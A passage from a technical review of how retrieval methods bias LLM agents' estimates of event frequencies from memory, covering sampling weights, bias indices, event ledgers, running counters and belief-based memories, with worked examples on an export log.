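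Yuan and colleagues' definition would also misclassify some wrong counts. If a search returned five of the 38 export failures and the model answered "five", the definition would label this a utilization failure because relevant records were in the prompt. But the model counted those records correctly, and the error came from retrieval.

Which gap is larger therefore depends on how much of the history the model receives. When a search for failures returned 20 failures and no successes, the retrieval gap was +96.2 points. Misreading two of those 20 records would change the estimate by only ten points. If the model receives the whole log, the retrieval gap is zero, and the main concern becomes the errors in counting and ordering that Oolong and Chen et al. measured.

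### Asking for the estimate differently

The easiest remedy would be a better prompt. One idea is to ask the model for several estimates and average them, since averaging one person's guesses can improve accuracy. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested this on models including GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The prompt asked for five estimates, each weighted by how likely the model thought it was. In one example, a model gave estimates between 0.5% and 5%, with a weighted average of 1.925%. When asked for a single number, it answered 2%.

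The main study covered anchoring, hindsight, base rates and two other sources of bias. Of 45 tests fixed in advance, 11 confirmed an effect in the predicted direction. Only one effect was large enough to matter by the study's standard, and it increased error.

A follow-up separately measured the effects of asking the model for weights and of using those weights in the average. Asking for weights raised three measures of error by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 percentage points, compared with asking for unweighted estimates. Using the weights instead of ignoring them changed the errors by less than 0.1 points. On problems with a calculable answer, having the model write out a short calculation worked much better and brought the error close to its minimum.

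Jhang did not test estimates from retrieved records, but there is little reason to expect averaging to correct a selection bias. If the prompt contains 20 failures and no successes, all five estimates rest on the same 20 failures, so averaging them can reduce random variation but not an error they share.

Telling models to be careful has also had mixed results. Chen and colleagues tried three methods on three models: telling them to process every text, suggesting that they count in groups and add up the totals, and having them write their own instructions first. None of these consistently improved accuracy, and large order effects remained. In Huang and colleagues' tests, prompts that warned against bias greatly reduced the models' tendency to pick the first option in a list, but lowered accuracy on the judgement questions by 4.4 points.

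Huang and colleagues also used activation steering, which directly changes a model's internal activity. This reduced the share of biased answers by 26% to 32%. It had almost no side effects on Llama, but correcting judgement biases lowered Qwen's scores on other tasks by up to 19 points. The method also requires access to the model's internals, which users of commercial models usually don't have.

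A prompt could instead supply the facts the model lacks, such as the total number of jobs, the search query and the rule that chose the records. An agent told that it was seeing the top 20 results of a search for "export failed", out of 1,000 jobs, would at least have a reason not to estimate a 100% failure rate. None of the studies above tested whether models use such information.

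## Measuring the bias of a retrieved sample and reweighting it

A retrieved set is a sample of the memory store, and survey statisticians have long worked with samples that over-represent one group. A pollster who interviews too many people from one small region can still estimate a national figure by giving those people's answers less weight, but the pollster has to know how likely each person was to be sampled. For an agent's memory, the equivalent is a record's inclusion probability, the chance that the retrieval rule selects it.

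### Counting each record by its chance of selection

The pollster's method is called inverse-probability weighting. If a record has an inclusion probability of π and the rule selects it, the program counts it 1/π times:

estimated number of failures = sum of 1/π over the failures in the sample

A failure with an inclusion probability of 1/90 appears in one sample out of 90 on average and counts as 90 failures when it does, so its average contribution is one. The same is true of every other failure, so the average estimate equals the true number of failures, provided that every record has some chance of selection.

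Suppose the export agent draws ten of the 900 older jobs at random, and ten of the 100 recent ones.

| Jobs | Failures among them | Inclusion probability | Each record counts as | Failures expected in the sample | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 older | 18 | 1/90 | 90 | 0.2 | 18 |
| 100 recent | 20 | 1/10 | 10 | 2 | 20 |

The weighted counts add up to 38, the true number of failures. Without the weights, the agent would expect 2.2 failures in 20 records, a rate of 11%.

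The estimates are right on average but vary widely, because each older failure in a sample adds 90 to the total. About 82% of samples contain no older failure, and their estimates average 20 failures, or 2%. About 17% contain exactly one, and their estimates average 110 failures, or 11%. The standard deviation across all samples is 41 failures, or 4.1 percentage points, which is larger than the failure rate.

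Twenty records drawn at random from the whole log would have almost the same standard deviation, 42 failures. The advantage of the split sample is that it always contains ten recent jobs for estimating the current rate, whereas a random sample would contain about two.

Very uneven probabilities make the method useless in practice. Suppose a program makes 20 random draws, with repeats allowed and probabilities proportional to the recency score in Generative Agents. A job from 90 days ago then has about one chance in 220,000 of appearing in the sample, and if it did appear, it would count as 220,000 jobs in a log of 1,000. A designer could avoid this by making some of the draws from the whole log with equal probability.

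### Where to place the draws

A program can reduce the variation by drawing more records from the groups where they help most. The standard rule, Neyman allocation, makes the number of draws from each group proportional to

group size × √(p(1 − p))

where p is the group's failure rate. For the export log, that gives 900 × 0.14 = 126 for older jobs and 100 × 0.4 = 40 for recent ones, so about 15 of the 20 draws should come from the older jobs. The standard deviation falls from 41 failures to 37.

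The rule requires a rough estimate of each group's rate in advance. In *LLM-Driven Online Aggregation for Unstructured Text Analytics*, Hui, Lu and colleagues (2026) get this estimate from a first round of draws. Their system groups texts by embedding similarity, has a language model classify a sample from each group, and then decides which groups to draw from next. It came within 1% of the correct answer in less than 4% of the time needed to process every text.

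Group sizes also solve an earlier problem with varied retrieval. Taking one record each from the 962 successes, 30 timeouts and eight permission errors gave a failure rate of 67%. If the program counts those three records 962, 30 and eight times, it gets the correct rate of 38/1,000, or 3.8%. This works only because each group contains a single outcome. If the group of 962 included a few failures, a single record drawn from it would almost certainly be a success, and the estimate would leave those failures out.

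Better placement can't make up for a very small sample. To estimate the export's historical rate with a standard error of one percentage point, a program needs about 270 randomly drawn records. That is a lot to put in a prompt, but a program can easily run a lightweight classifier on each record.

*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) describes a commercial system that works this way. A user might ask how many diabetes patients stopped taking a drug because their blood sugar stayed high, which can be determined only from the text of their notes. The database counts the patients who pass the ordinary filters, such as age and diagnosis, and draws up to 1,000 of them at random. A classifier estimates the probability that each sampled record meets the criterion, and the system multiplies the average probability by the number of patients who passed the filters. In tests, 99%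 of estimates took less than 3.8 seconds.

The system also gives a range that should contain the true count 90% of the time. For customers whose data the developers had not used to set the ranges, the range contained the true count 92% of the time. The "true count" is the number of records a slower language model would accept, so the test doesn't show whether that model accepts the right records.

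Although the sampling was random, the estimates were about 15% too high in total. The classifier's probabilities were nearly correct on average across all records, but not for each criterion. Random sampling removes the retrieval gap but not errors in reading the sampled records.

*Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) warns that counting directly from a quickly computed score can give arbitrarily bad results, and recommends using such scores to decide where to sample. A similarity score is also a quick guess about which records describe failures. A program could use it to set each record's chance of being sampled, then weight the sampled records to correct for the unequal chances.

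### Why weights can't repair top-k retrieval

Top-k retrieval gives every record an inclusion probability of 1 or 0. When a search for failures returns 20 records, each has a weight of 1/1, so the weighted count is still 20. The other 18 failures are missing from the sample, and their weight would be 1/0, which is undefined.

A better formula can't solve this, because the same 20 records could come from a log with 38 failures or from one with 500.

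Small random changes to the store don't help much. In one test, *Causal Memory Policy* removed each memory from the store with a 10% chance before searching for the top six. The search still returned the same six memories in 52.2% of tries. Of 113 memories that the questions required, 61 never appeared in the results.

An agent that knows how the search ranks memories can sometimes learn from what the search doesn't return. For example, if the search ranks failures first, successes at the end of the list suggest that few failures are left to find.

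*Memory Manipulation* (Leung, 2026) analyses this kind of reasoning in an economic model. A person has to decide which of two claims is true, and evidence for one is easier to recall than evidence for the other. The person knows how likely they are to recall each kind of evidence and allows for it. If they recall no evidence for the claim whose evidence is easier to remember, they have a reason to doubt that claim, because such evidence would probably have come to mind if it existed.

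With this correction, skewed recall doesn't change people's average belief. But if the skew is strong enough, people with very large memories can become almost certain of the wrong claim. They don't know how many memories they hold, so they can't tell how much contrary evidence they have failed to recall. An agent's software can avoid that part of the problem by putting the total number of records in the prompt.

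### An index of retrieval bias

Even when a sample can't be corrected, it may be possible to measure how unrepresentative it is. Chergui and colleagues propose a Retrieval Bias Index for this. It compares q, the share of retrievals that go to each record, with p, the share that would go to it under a chosen reference:

B = sum of q × ln(q/p) over all records

This quantity, averaged over queries, is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. It is zero when retrieval matches the reference and grows as retrieval concentrates on records that have low probability under the reference.

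The calculation is easier to follow with just two groups, failures and successes. Suppose the reference is the export log itself, with 3.8% failures, and 60% of retrieved records are failures. Then

B = 0.6 × ln(0.6/0.038) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.962) = 1.30

If every retrieved record were a failure, B would be 3.27.

Chergui and colleagues apply the same formula to three groupings of the records. Grouping by age gives temporal bias, grouping by outcome gives confirmation bias, and grouping by similarity of content gives availability bias. None of these biases can exceed the total bias.

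The separate scores help to locate a problem. In the simulated mobile network, a memory that returned the newest records had a total bias of 9.62. The temporal component accounted for 9.35 of that, so adjusting how often the memory returned failures would have made little difference.

These numbers depend heavily on the reference. The memory could hold up to 512 records, and a reference that weighted them equally could produce a value of at most ln 512, or about 6.2. A value of 9.62 therefore means that the reference gave the newest records much less than an equal share.

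### Tilting the sample towards failures

Chergui and colleagues also derive a way to control the mix of outcomes. Their program gives every record a score and draws five at random, with chances proportional to e^score. Adding a bonus δ to the score of each failure multiplies its weight by e^δ, which leads to what they call the tilt law:

retrieved successes / retrieved failures = R × e^−δ

Here R is the ratio of successes to failures without the bonus. The designer sets δ = ln R to get equal numbers of each. The law applies only to random draws. If the program always took the five highest-scoring memories, increasing δ would have no effect until a failure overtook a success, and then the mix would change abruptly.

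In a test on a fixed store, R was 9.91, so the law predicted that a bonus of ln 9.91 = 2.29 would balance the sample. For bonuses between 0 and 1, the measured ratios differed from the law's predictions by an average of 6.1%. The law was less accurate for larger bonuses. At δ = 3, it predicted a ratio of 0.49, but the measured ratio levelled off at 1.60.

The number of available failures sets the limit. If the candidates include only two failures, a sample of five must contain at least three successes, a success-to-failure ratio of at least 1.5, however large the bonus. In this test, the bonus that should have balanced the sample was outside the range where the law worked well, and the sample never became balanced.

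The memory therefore also has to control which records it deletes, because deleting the oldest first would remove failures needed for the tilt. Chergui and colleagues instead use stratified eviction, which reserves some space for each kind of outcome and keeps a random sample of the records within each.

Stratified eviction could also preserve the event rate if the program records how many successes and failures it has seen. Suppose the export agent has room for 200 records and keeps all 38 failures and a random 162 of the 962 successes. Failures then make up 19% of the store. Using the recorded totals, the program can count each stored success 962/162, or about 5.9, times and recover the original failure rate of 3.8%.

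A program can undo a tilt in the same way if it records the size of the bonus. In the export log, successes outnumber failures by 25.3 to 1, so a bonus of ln 25.3 = 3.23 would produce a balanced sample. If ten records include five failures, and each failure counts as 1/25.3 of a success, the estimated rate is

(5/25.3) / (5/25.3 + 5) = 3.8%

This assumes that the scores are otherwise equal and that the store is much larger than the sample. The agent could then see plenty of failures and still estimate without bias how common they are. Chergui and colleagues use the tilt only to choose records, not to estimate rates.

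### What a low score means

The balanced target is unsuitable for an agent that estimates frequencies directly from its sample. Against a reference with equal shares of successes and failures, a sample with 50% failures has a confirmation bias of zero, while a sample that matches the export log's 3.8% failure rate has a bias of 0.53. A memory system could therefore reduce its measured bias by making the agent's estimate of the failure rate less accurate.

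Balance makes sense for the study's task, where agents must learn which network settings work and which don't. Chergui and colleagues acknowledge that choosing the reference is a design decision. For estimating frequencies, the natural reference is the store's own mix of outcomes, provided nothing is missing from the store, but calculating that mix already answers the question.

The study compared several memories by having two simulated agents negotiate, one trying to save energy and the other to reduce delays. The table shows how far their agreements were from a calculated fair compromise, so lower is better.

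| Memory | Distance from the compromise | Retrieval Bias Index |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed method | 4.66 | 0.76 (lowest) |
| A-MEM | 4.82 | Second highest |
| Newest records | 4.89 | 9.62 (highest) |
| Similarity search | 5.13 | In between |
| Generative Agents score | 6.18 | In between |
| Reflexion | 6.22 | In between |
| No memory | 7.00 | – |

The proposed method had the lowest bias and the best result, but the two memories with the highest bias came second and third. The differences among the top three are also small. The proposed method leads A-MEM by only 0.16 in the table, and its own distance was 4.49 ± 0.20 across runs with different random seeds. These results don't show that lower bias generally leads to better agreements.

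Chergui and colleagues also prove that retrieval bias can raise the probability of breaking the network's delay limit by at most √(B/2). This bound reaches 100 percentage points at B = 2, so it gives no information for any higher value. With the proposed method, B is 0.76, and the bound still allows an increase of 62 points. Guaranteeing an increase of no more than one point would require a B of 0.0002. The researchers say the bound is too loose to be a numerical guarantee when bias is high.

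These experiments used no language model. A fixed script made the agents' decisions, which made it easier to isolate the effect of memory. The study shows how different rules select records, but not what a language model would believe after reading them.

### Reserving places for random records

*Causal Memory Policy* reserves part of the prompt for records drawn with known probabilities, in order to measure how useful each memory is. If a search never returns a memory, the agent's results are the same with or without that memory in the store, so the memory appears worthless.

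In the main experiments, the prompt had room for six memories. The search chose the four best matches, and the other two came at random from a pool of about 32. Over 90 trials, the program gave each memory in the pool five or six random appearances, so the probabilities were known exactly. Randomly including or excluding each memory independently would have left about a third of them with fewer than five appearances. The estimated value of a memory is the average score of answers with it in the prompt minus the average score without it.

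In one example, the question was which streaming service a user had started using most recently. A relevant memory ranked 23rd out of 458, so it never appeared in the 90 trials that varied only the contents of the store, and its estimated value was exactly zero. With reserved places, it appeared six times and its estimated value was 0.70 (standard error 0.33).

Across LongMemEval questions, the method raised the chance that a required memory gets a higher value than one that isn't required from 0.54 to 0.66. Guessing would give 0.5. On LoCoMo, the chance was 0.78 when the program calculated a separate value for each question and 0.58 when it used one value for all questions.

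Random records displace better matches. The average word-overlap score of the answers fell from 0.223 to 0.197, which could be due to chance. Two questions accounted for most of the drop, and the median change was zero.

The main weakness is that the researchers built the pool knowing which memories the questions required. When they used the whole store instead, 63.9% of its 487 memories had no random appearances and none had five. The practical methods they tried for choosing a smaller pool found almost none of the required memories.

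In a follow-up, *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, Behnam (2026) shows that the values of memories also can't be determined when an agent always retrieves the same number of them. Suppose every answer uses two memories. Raising the value of every memory by one point and lowering the agent's baseline score by two points leaves every predicted result unchanged, so no number of trials can show which values are right.

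Behnam found that this problem affected every memory in all 55 set-ups tested across 14 benchmarks. Varying the number of memories and adding some that the agent had rarely retrieved raised the share of memories that could be valued in one large store from 0.1% to 79.7%. Accuracy fell by 2.6 percentage points on HotpotQA and rose by 2.7 on LoCoMo.

Frequency questions don't have this second problem. A program can read the outcome in each record directly, so it can use samples of a fixed size as long as it knows the inclusion probabilities. It also doesn't need to decide which records are useful, so it can sample from the whole store.

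A memory's effect on the score can even be a misleading measure of its value when the question asks for a count. One question in *Causal Memory Policy* asked for the total number of hours a user had spent gaming, and the correct answer was 140. Including a memory about ten of those hours, spent on one game, lowered the average score by 0.26. The model tended to report the ten hours instead of the total. Across the LongMemEval questions, accuracy stayed near 20% until the prompt contained every required memory, and then rose to 73%.

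Reserved places could nevertheless give an agent both good examples and an unbiased rate. Suppose a search for failures fills ten places with the ten best matches, all of them failures, and the program draws ten more records at random from the remaining 990. The best matches were certain to appear, so each counts once. Each random record counts 99 times. The remaining records include 28 failures, so the expected total is

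10 + 99 × (10 × 28/990) = 38

The standard deviation of this estimate is 52 failures, higher than the 42 for 20 random records because half the places are used for examples.

One prompt would therefore give only a rough estimate, but software could combine the random draws from many prompts. With ten draws from each of 100 prompts, a simple random sample would have a standard error of 0.6 percentage points. Reading every record in a log of 1,000 jobs would be just as easy, but sampling would save much more work in a store of a million records, where the standard error would be about the same. Sampling still makes sense only when exact counting is impractical, for example because a model has to interpret each text.

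### The experiment that is missing

No study covered here varies the retrieval rule over a memory store with known event rates and records how often the agent then says those events happen, though several come close.

*Memory Contagion* (2026) compares the store rate with the retrieved rate. The researchers mixed biased and unbiased records in known proportions, then measured the share of biased records in the top five results. That share was 50% when 40% of the stored records were biased, 77% when 60% were, and 80% when 80% were. The paper describes this as retrieval in proportion to prevalence, but the 17-point gap at 60% would matter for a frequency estimate, though the agents did not make any.

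*Evaluating Memory Structure in LLM Agents* (Shutova, Olenina et al., 2026) tested agents with questions about known lists of payments and varied the number of retrieved records. Accuracy was high for short lists but fell once the payments no longer fitted into the retrieved set. On the longest lists, an agent using Gemini 3.1 Pro and ordinary retrieval answered none of the payment questions correctly. Other questions were about which kind of film a user had watched more often, or how likely the user was to enjoy a thriller. Answers were graded only as right or wrong, so the results don't show whether the agents' estimates were too high or too low.

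In one case, *Agent Memory as Recommendation* (2026) compares methods of selecting messages to answer how many festivals a user had mentioned. The answer depended on six messages, which an initial search ranked between 4th and 51st. Almost every method that left out one of the six led to a wrong count.

A direct experiment could use many versions of the export log. A program would generate 1,000 records for each version, with a failure rate of 2%, 10% or 50%. In some versions, the rate would change near the end. The agent would estimate the rate from records chosen in different ways. For the log used throughout, these are the errors to expect if the agent takes its records at face value:

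| Records in the prompt | Expected retrieved rate | Error in the historical rate |
|---|---|---|
| Top 20 for "export failed" | 100% | +96.2 points |
| Top 20 for "export succeeded" | 0% | −3.8 points |
| Newest 20 | 20% | +16.2 points |
| Ten older and ten recent, unweighted | 11% | +7.2 points |
| Ten older and ten recent, weighted | 3.8% | 0 |
| 20 at random | 3.8% | 0 |
| Whole log | 3.8% | 0 |

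The search for failures is the most revealing condition because the prompt contains 20 failures whether the true rate is 2%, 10% or 50%. If the agent gives the same estimates in all three cases, they contain no information about the failure rate. If the agent also knows the total number of jobs, the best answer it can give is that there were at least 20 failures, and the experiment should check whether it gives that answer.

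As in the ten-record test suggested earlier, the experimenters should also vary the prompt's description of how the software chose the records. One version should include each record's weight, and a program should calculate the weighted estimate too. If the model's answer differs from the program's, the model has misread the records or misused the weights.

Each trial needs a newly generated log, because repeating a search on the same log normally returns the same records. With 100 logs, a true rate of 10% and 20 random records from each log, chance alone would typically shift the average retrieved rate by about 0.7 percentage points, so an average bias of two or three points would be detectable.

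Experimenters should record the store rate, the retrieved rate and the stated estimate in every trial, keeping the sign of each error. They should ask the agent for the historical and current rates separately, and for a range it is 90% sure contains the answer. They could also offer the agent a check that prevents a failure at a known cost, to see whether a wrong estimate leads to a wrong decision.

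The whole-log condition would show how much error remains without any selection, which is unlikely to be zero. When Yang and colleagues gave a model complete histories and asked how often an action occurred, it was right every time for 14 events but only 80% of the time for 53.

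## Keeping counts and probabilities instead of sampling memories

Language models make more counting mistakes as the number of events grows, even when they can see the whole history, but ordinary software doesn't. If the export log is a table with one row per job, a program can count the 38 failures and all 1,000 jobs, then divide. It retrieves no examples, so there is no retrieval gap. The remaining difficulty is building the right table and deciding which rows to count.

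### An event ledger and a program that counts

TallyMem, a system that Yang and colleagues built, separates deciding what to count from counting it.

Before anyone asks a question, the system turns the agent's history into an event ledger with one row per step. Software fills in what it can read directly, such as the step number and the tool. A language model adds the objects involved, the outcome and any changes, and must quote the log text that supports each outcome. If the quote isn't in the log, the software sets the outcome to "unknown" but keeps the row, so a bad annotation doesn't shrink the denominator.

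When a question arrives, a model writes a specification with a range of steps, the conditions a row must meet, and an operation such as counting, listing, grouping or finding the first or last match. A program applies this specification to every row and gives the answering model the result, the conditions and the matching step numbers. The answering model also reads passages that a retrieval method called Trajectory Memory selects from the original history.

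For "How often has the export failed?", a query that groups jobs by outcome would return 962 successes and 38 failures. The query language has no arithmetic, so the answering model would still have to calculate the rate.

If no row meets a query's conditions, TallyMem discards the query, because the model may have used the wrong term. This safeguard also keeps a true count of zero from reaching the answering model, which then has to rely on the retrieved passages when asked about an event that never happened.

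### How much counting helps

Yang and colleagues compared TallyMem with Trajectory Memory alone and with putting as much of the history as possible in the prompt. The model Qwen3-32B wrote the answers in these tests:

| Test | Questions | History in the prompt | Trajectory Memory | TallyMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlled probe | 645 | 49.3% | 82.8% | 93.8% |
| MINTEval, histories of code changes | 776 | 39.2% | 35.2% | 49.0% |
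| AMA-Bench, histories of agents' actions | 2,496 | 65.0% | 69.8% | 71.1% |

The controlled probe gives the clearest evidence about counting, because a script computed the correct answers from the raw logs without using a model or the ledger. But much of the 11-point gain depends on how the questions are worded. Trajectory Memory has its own simple counter, which is triggered by the phrase "how many times". On histories from simulated homes, it answered 100% of questions with that phrase correctly, but only 46.7% when the same questions began with "how often". TallyMem answered every question correctly with either wording.

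Putting the history in the prompt scored low partly because the software histories were all too long to fit. But the fall in accuracy mentioned earlier, from 100% for 14 events to 80% for 53, occurred in 20 histories where the model could see every relevant step.

A correct total helps only if the answering model uses it. With the smaller Qwen3-8B, TallyMem's accuracy on those 20 histories fell to 75% for the largest counts. In each error, the model recounted the listed steps instead of using the total it was given.

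The MINTEval test used 99 code repositories that had no role in developing TallyMem. The largest gains were on questions about the order in which files changed and about a variable's past values. On counting questions, TallyMem scored 47.5% and a model with the history in its prompt scored 52.5%, a difference that chance could explain. The overall gain on this test is therefore not evidence that TallyMem counts better than a model reading the history.

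TallyMem improved accuracy only slightly on AMA-Bench, partly because most of the benchmark's questions don't require combining many events. It used its computed results only for the 212 questions whose queries matched more than 15 events. Accuracy on those questions rose from 43.9% to 59.4%, which accounts for the whole improvement.

### Counting the wrong events

The program counts whatever the specification describes, even if that isn't what the user meant. Yang and colleagues examined 148 wrong answers for which TallyMem had supplied a computed result. They excluded unclear cases and those where the reference answer or the judge was at fault, which left 104. The specification caused 51 of these errors, the ledger 21 and the answering model 21. The other 11 were in parts of the question that the computed result didn't cover.

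In most of the specification errors, the specification selected the wrong events. For example, a condition for "drawer 1" also matched drawer 10. In 26 of the 51 cases, the model's reading of the question was defensible, but the reference answer was based on a different reading.

The same kind of disagreement could arise over the export log. Suppose 50 of the 962 successful jobs failed once before succeeding on an automatic retry. The failure rate is 3.8% if only a job's final outcome counts and 8.8% if any failed attempt makes the job a failure. Both calculations are correct, so the agent should state which definition it used.

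It didn't help to ask the model for five specifications and keep the results that agreed, because the model tended to repeat the same misreading. Letting it write its own Python programs lowered accuracy on the probe from 93.8% to 86.2%.

These errors are at least easier to find than a miscount in a model's final answer, because TallyMem lists its conditions and the matching steps. Checking the total alone isn't enough, because a query that wrongly includes one event and misses another still gives the right total.

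### Building a table from documents

An export log already has an outcome for every job, but many memories are plain text. *Structured RAG for Answering Aggregative Questions* describes S-RAG, a system that builds a table from such text when it stores the documents. A language model reads 12 sample documents and 10 sample questions and proposes a schema (the columns, with their types and descriptions). It then fills in one row per document. When a question arrives, a model translates it into SQL, a standard database language, and a program runs the query over the whole table.

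The results depend heavily on the schema:

| Collection | Similarity search | S-RAG, schema written by the model | S-RAG, schema prepared by the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 invented hotel pages | 33.1% | 51.8% | 89.9% |
| 22 articles on football World Cups | 67.6% | 76.9% | 85.6% |
| Financial reports (50 questions) | 59.8% | 23.4% | 72.5% |

The hotel pages are the fairest test, since a model that saw no documents could already answer 71% of the World Cup questions.

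An incomplete sample can distort an average. When asked for the average number of goals per World Cup, the model calculated 133.8 because similarity search had supplied figures for only 13 of the 22 tournaments. The correct answer was 123.64.

On the financial reports, the schema written by the model did worse than ordinary search. It described one column as the company's capital expenditure without giving a unit. The system then recorded both one million and one billion as "1", so later queries could not distinguish them. The researchers' schema avoided such problems and took a few hours to prepare.

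### When the table has no column for the question

If the ledger records only whether each export succeeded or failed, no query over it can show how often the export failed because a password had expired.

TallyMem had this problem with exit codes, the numbers that commands return when they finish. Its ledger didn't record them, so it answered questions about non-zero codes using the "failure" outcome instead. But a search command that finds nothing can return a non-zero code without having failed. TallyMem got 30.6% of these questions right, and specifications written by the researchers did no better.

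When TallyMem's model detects that no query fits, the system falls back on retrieved passages. S-RAG's hybrid mode uses the table to narrow down the documents, then runs a similarity search on those that remain. For the password question, this would reduce 1,000 records to 38 failures. A model should then read all 38, because a top-20 search would again cap the count at 20. If the original error messages are still in the store, the system can save the causes it finds as a new column for later questions.

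Zhu and colleagues built DFA, which uses no schema and tries to find every passage relevant to each question. It resolves ambiguities in the question, then narrows the collection with text filters. It keeps the passages it filters out so it can return to an earlier selection if it has removed too much. Finally, a model reads the remaining passages in batches and merges repeated mentions of the same item.

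Zhu and colleagues tested DFA with GPT-4o-mini on a collection of 16,294 passages, about 1% of which were relevant to the questions. DFA found 21.1% of the passages it needed, and the next best method found 9.2%. On a smaller collection without the unrelated documents, the figures were 62.3% and 9.6%.

Better coverage didn't always produce better counts. On the smaller collection, DFA's counts were off by 2.7 items on average, less than any other method's. On the full collection they were off by 3.2, compared with 2.3 for ordinary similarity search. Ordinary search had found less than 1% of the evidence, so its counts must have been largely guesses. Many of the right answers were small numbers, so a small guess would be fairly accurate.

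With the newer Gemini 3 Flash, DFA found much more of the evidence in the full collection, but still only 49%. It was off by 2.9 items.

### Running counters

If users often ask about the export's failure rate, the software can keep a counter for failures and another for successes instead of scanning a ledger each time. It adds one to the appropriate counter after each job. After 1,000 jobs, the counters are at 38 failures and 962 successes, a historical failure rate of 3.8%.

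Counters can also provide a cautious estimate when there is little history. A common method starts from a Beta distribution, which describes how plausible each possible failure rate is. Beta(1,1) treats every rate from 0% to 100% as equally plausible. Each failure adds one to its first number and each success adds one to its second, so the export log produces Beta(39, 963). The mean of that distribution is

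(38 + 1) / (1,000 + 2) = 39/1,002 = 3.9%

The starting values strongly affect the estimate after a few jobs but hardly change it after 1,000. If the first 20 jobs all succeed, the estimate is 1/22, or 4.5%, instead of 0%. If the first job fails, the estimate is 2/3, or 67%, which is probably too high for an export. A designer who expects a rate of about 5% could start from Beta(1,19), and one failure would then raise the estimate only to 9.5%.

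All of this assumes a constant failure rate. To track the current rate, the software can keep another pair of counters that gives less weight to older jobs. After each job, it multiplies both counters by a decay factor, such as 0.98, and then adds one to the counter for the latest outcome. The estimate is the failure counter divided by the sum of the two.

The table shows how well different factors would estimate the current rate of 20% on day 100. The combined error includes bias and chance variation.

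| Decay factor per job | Expected estimate | Bias (points) | Standard error (points) | Combined error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20.0% | 0 | 9.2 | 9.2 |
| 0.98 | 17.6% | −2.4 | 4.0 | 4.6 |
| 0.998 | 5.8% | −14.2 | 0.9 | 14.3 |

Using exactly the last 100 jobs gave a combined error of 4.0 points. A factor of 0.98 does almost as well and doesn't require knowing when the rate changed, but the designer has to guess how quickly the rate is likely to change. Adding Beta(1,1) to the decayed counters would also pull the estimate towards 50%, so the historical rate is a better starting point for this pair.

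The software has to update both pairs of counters after every export, including the successful ones. If it updated them only after failures, the Beta estimate would be 39/40, or 97.5%, no matter how many exports had succeeded.

Counters also lose the details of each event. They can't show whether failures were more common on Mondays unless the designer set up a separate counter for each day, and they can't show that a retry was counted twice. A ledger can show both, and a program can use it to rebuild the counters after an error.

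### Memories that store probabilities

Some agent memory systems store a probability with each record. This probability usually expresses how likely a statement is to be true or a memory is to be useful, not how often an event happens.

*Belief Memory* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes BeliefMem, which keeps several possible explanations for what an agent has observed. After repeated timeouts from an API, it could store both "the API has failed" and "the API is temporarily limiting requests". The second explanation gives the agent a reason to try again, so it is less likely to repeat the mistake of the agent in Du's example, which gave up on a working API.

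Each new piece of supporting evidence raises a conclusion's probability:

new probability = 1 − (1 − old probability) × (1 − strength of the evidence)

A language model judges the strength of each new observation, and the system caps the conclusion's probability at 0.99. If the probability starts at 0.7, three observations of strength 0.7 raise it to 0.91, 0.97 and then 0.99. Evidence for a competing conclusion cuts the probability to 0.25.

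These numbers can't be used as event rates. Suppose the system stores "the export works" and "the export is broken" as competing conclusions. After hundreds of successes, the first has a probability of 0.99, and one failure cuts it to 0.25. Another success with strength 0.7 then raises it to 0.78. The values depend mostly on the last few jobs, not on whether 2% or 20% of all jobs failed. Liao and colleagues describe them as confidence scores, not calibrated probabilities.

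BeliefMem did help agents complete tasks. In ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, it completed 59.9% of tasks using half of the available training examples, while the best competing method completed 54.0%. Most of the benefit came from keeping alternative conclusions. Success fell to 28.7% when the system kept only the most likely conclusion, and to 51.8% when it kept all of them but hid their probabilities.

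*Memory as Belief* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does use a Beta distribution, but for the chance that a memory will help with the current task. They point out that a memory that helped in its only attempt shouldn't rank above one that helped in 97 of 100. Starting from a Beta(1,1) prior, the estimated chances would be 67% and 96%. The first estimate is also far less certain, which a success rate alone wouldn't show.

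Their system, BEAM, uses a small trained model to predict the distribution from the task and the memory. BEAM then draws a random value from each memory's distribution and retrieves the memories with the highest values. A little-tested memory has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high value and is tested again. To learn which memories helped, BEAM repeats the task, leaving out a different retrieved memory each time.

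BEAM's average score across five benchmarks was 3.93 points above the best alternative with one language model and 2.43 points above it with another. The benchmarks tested reasoning and coding, not estimates of frequency.

### When weighing the evidence makes a difference

More careful updating isn't always useful. Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, built a memory that stores a probability for each possible value of a fact, such as a person's employer, and updates it with Bayes' rule. Singh then replaced this with a simple rule that always treats the latest value as true.

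On 385 questions from LoCoMo, the change made no clear difference. A language-model judge accepted 69.6% of answers with Bayesian updating and 72.5% with the simple rule, but Bayesian updating scored slightly higher on word overlap. LoCoMo's conversations rarely contain conflicting claims of differing reliability, so the more complex method had little to resolve. Listing every value the system had seen for a fact mattered more, especially for questions whose answers were lists.

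Singh then wrote 60 scenarios in which people made conflicting statements about a fact. A language model judged each statement's reliability from its wording, giving less weight to "I think" than to "confirmed". In the four types of scenario meant to be realistic, these were the average scores for naming the current value:

| Method | Correct |
|---|---|
| Bayesian updating with estimated reliability | 100% |
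| Language model reading every statement | 90% |
| Latest value | 67% |
| Most frequent value | 46% |

Singh designed most of these scenarios so that confident statements were true, which favours the Bayesian method. In a fifth type of scenario, where confident statements were false, the Bayesian method scored 0%. Choosing the most frequent value did poorly partly because, in some cases, a fact had just changed and the old value still had more mentions.

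For an export log written by software, every outcome is about equally reliable, so weighing them differently would add little. Reliability matters more when an agent grades its own work. The agent in the earlier example that wrote database queries marked only 16.4% of them as wrong, because it gave a failing grade to just 24% of its wrong queries and to 10% of its correct ones. A program that knew those two shares could recover the true rate:

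(16.4% − 10%) / (24% − 10%) = 46%

This correction is fragile when grades are this unreliable. If the agent had marked 18.4% as wrong, the formula would give 60%. Someone also has to check a sample of the grades independently to learn the two shares.

### Choosing a remedy

The best method depends on whether the designer can predict the questions:

| Method | Best suited to | Main cost | What the designer needs beforehand |
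|---|---|---|---|
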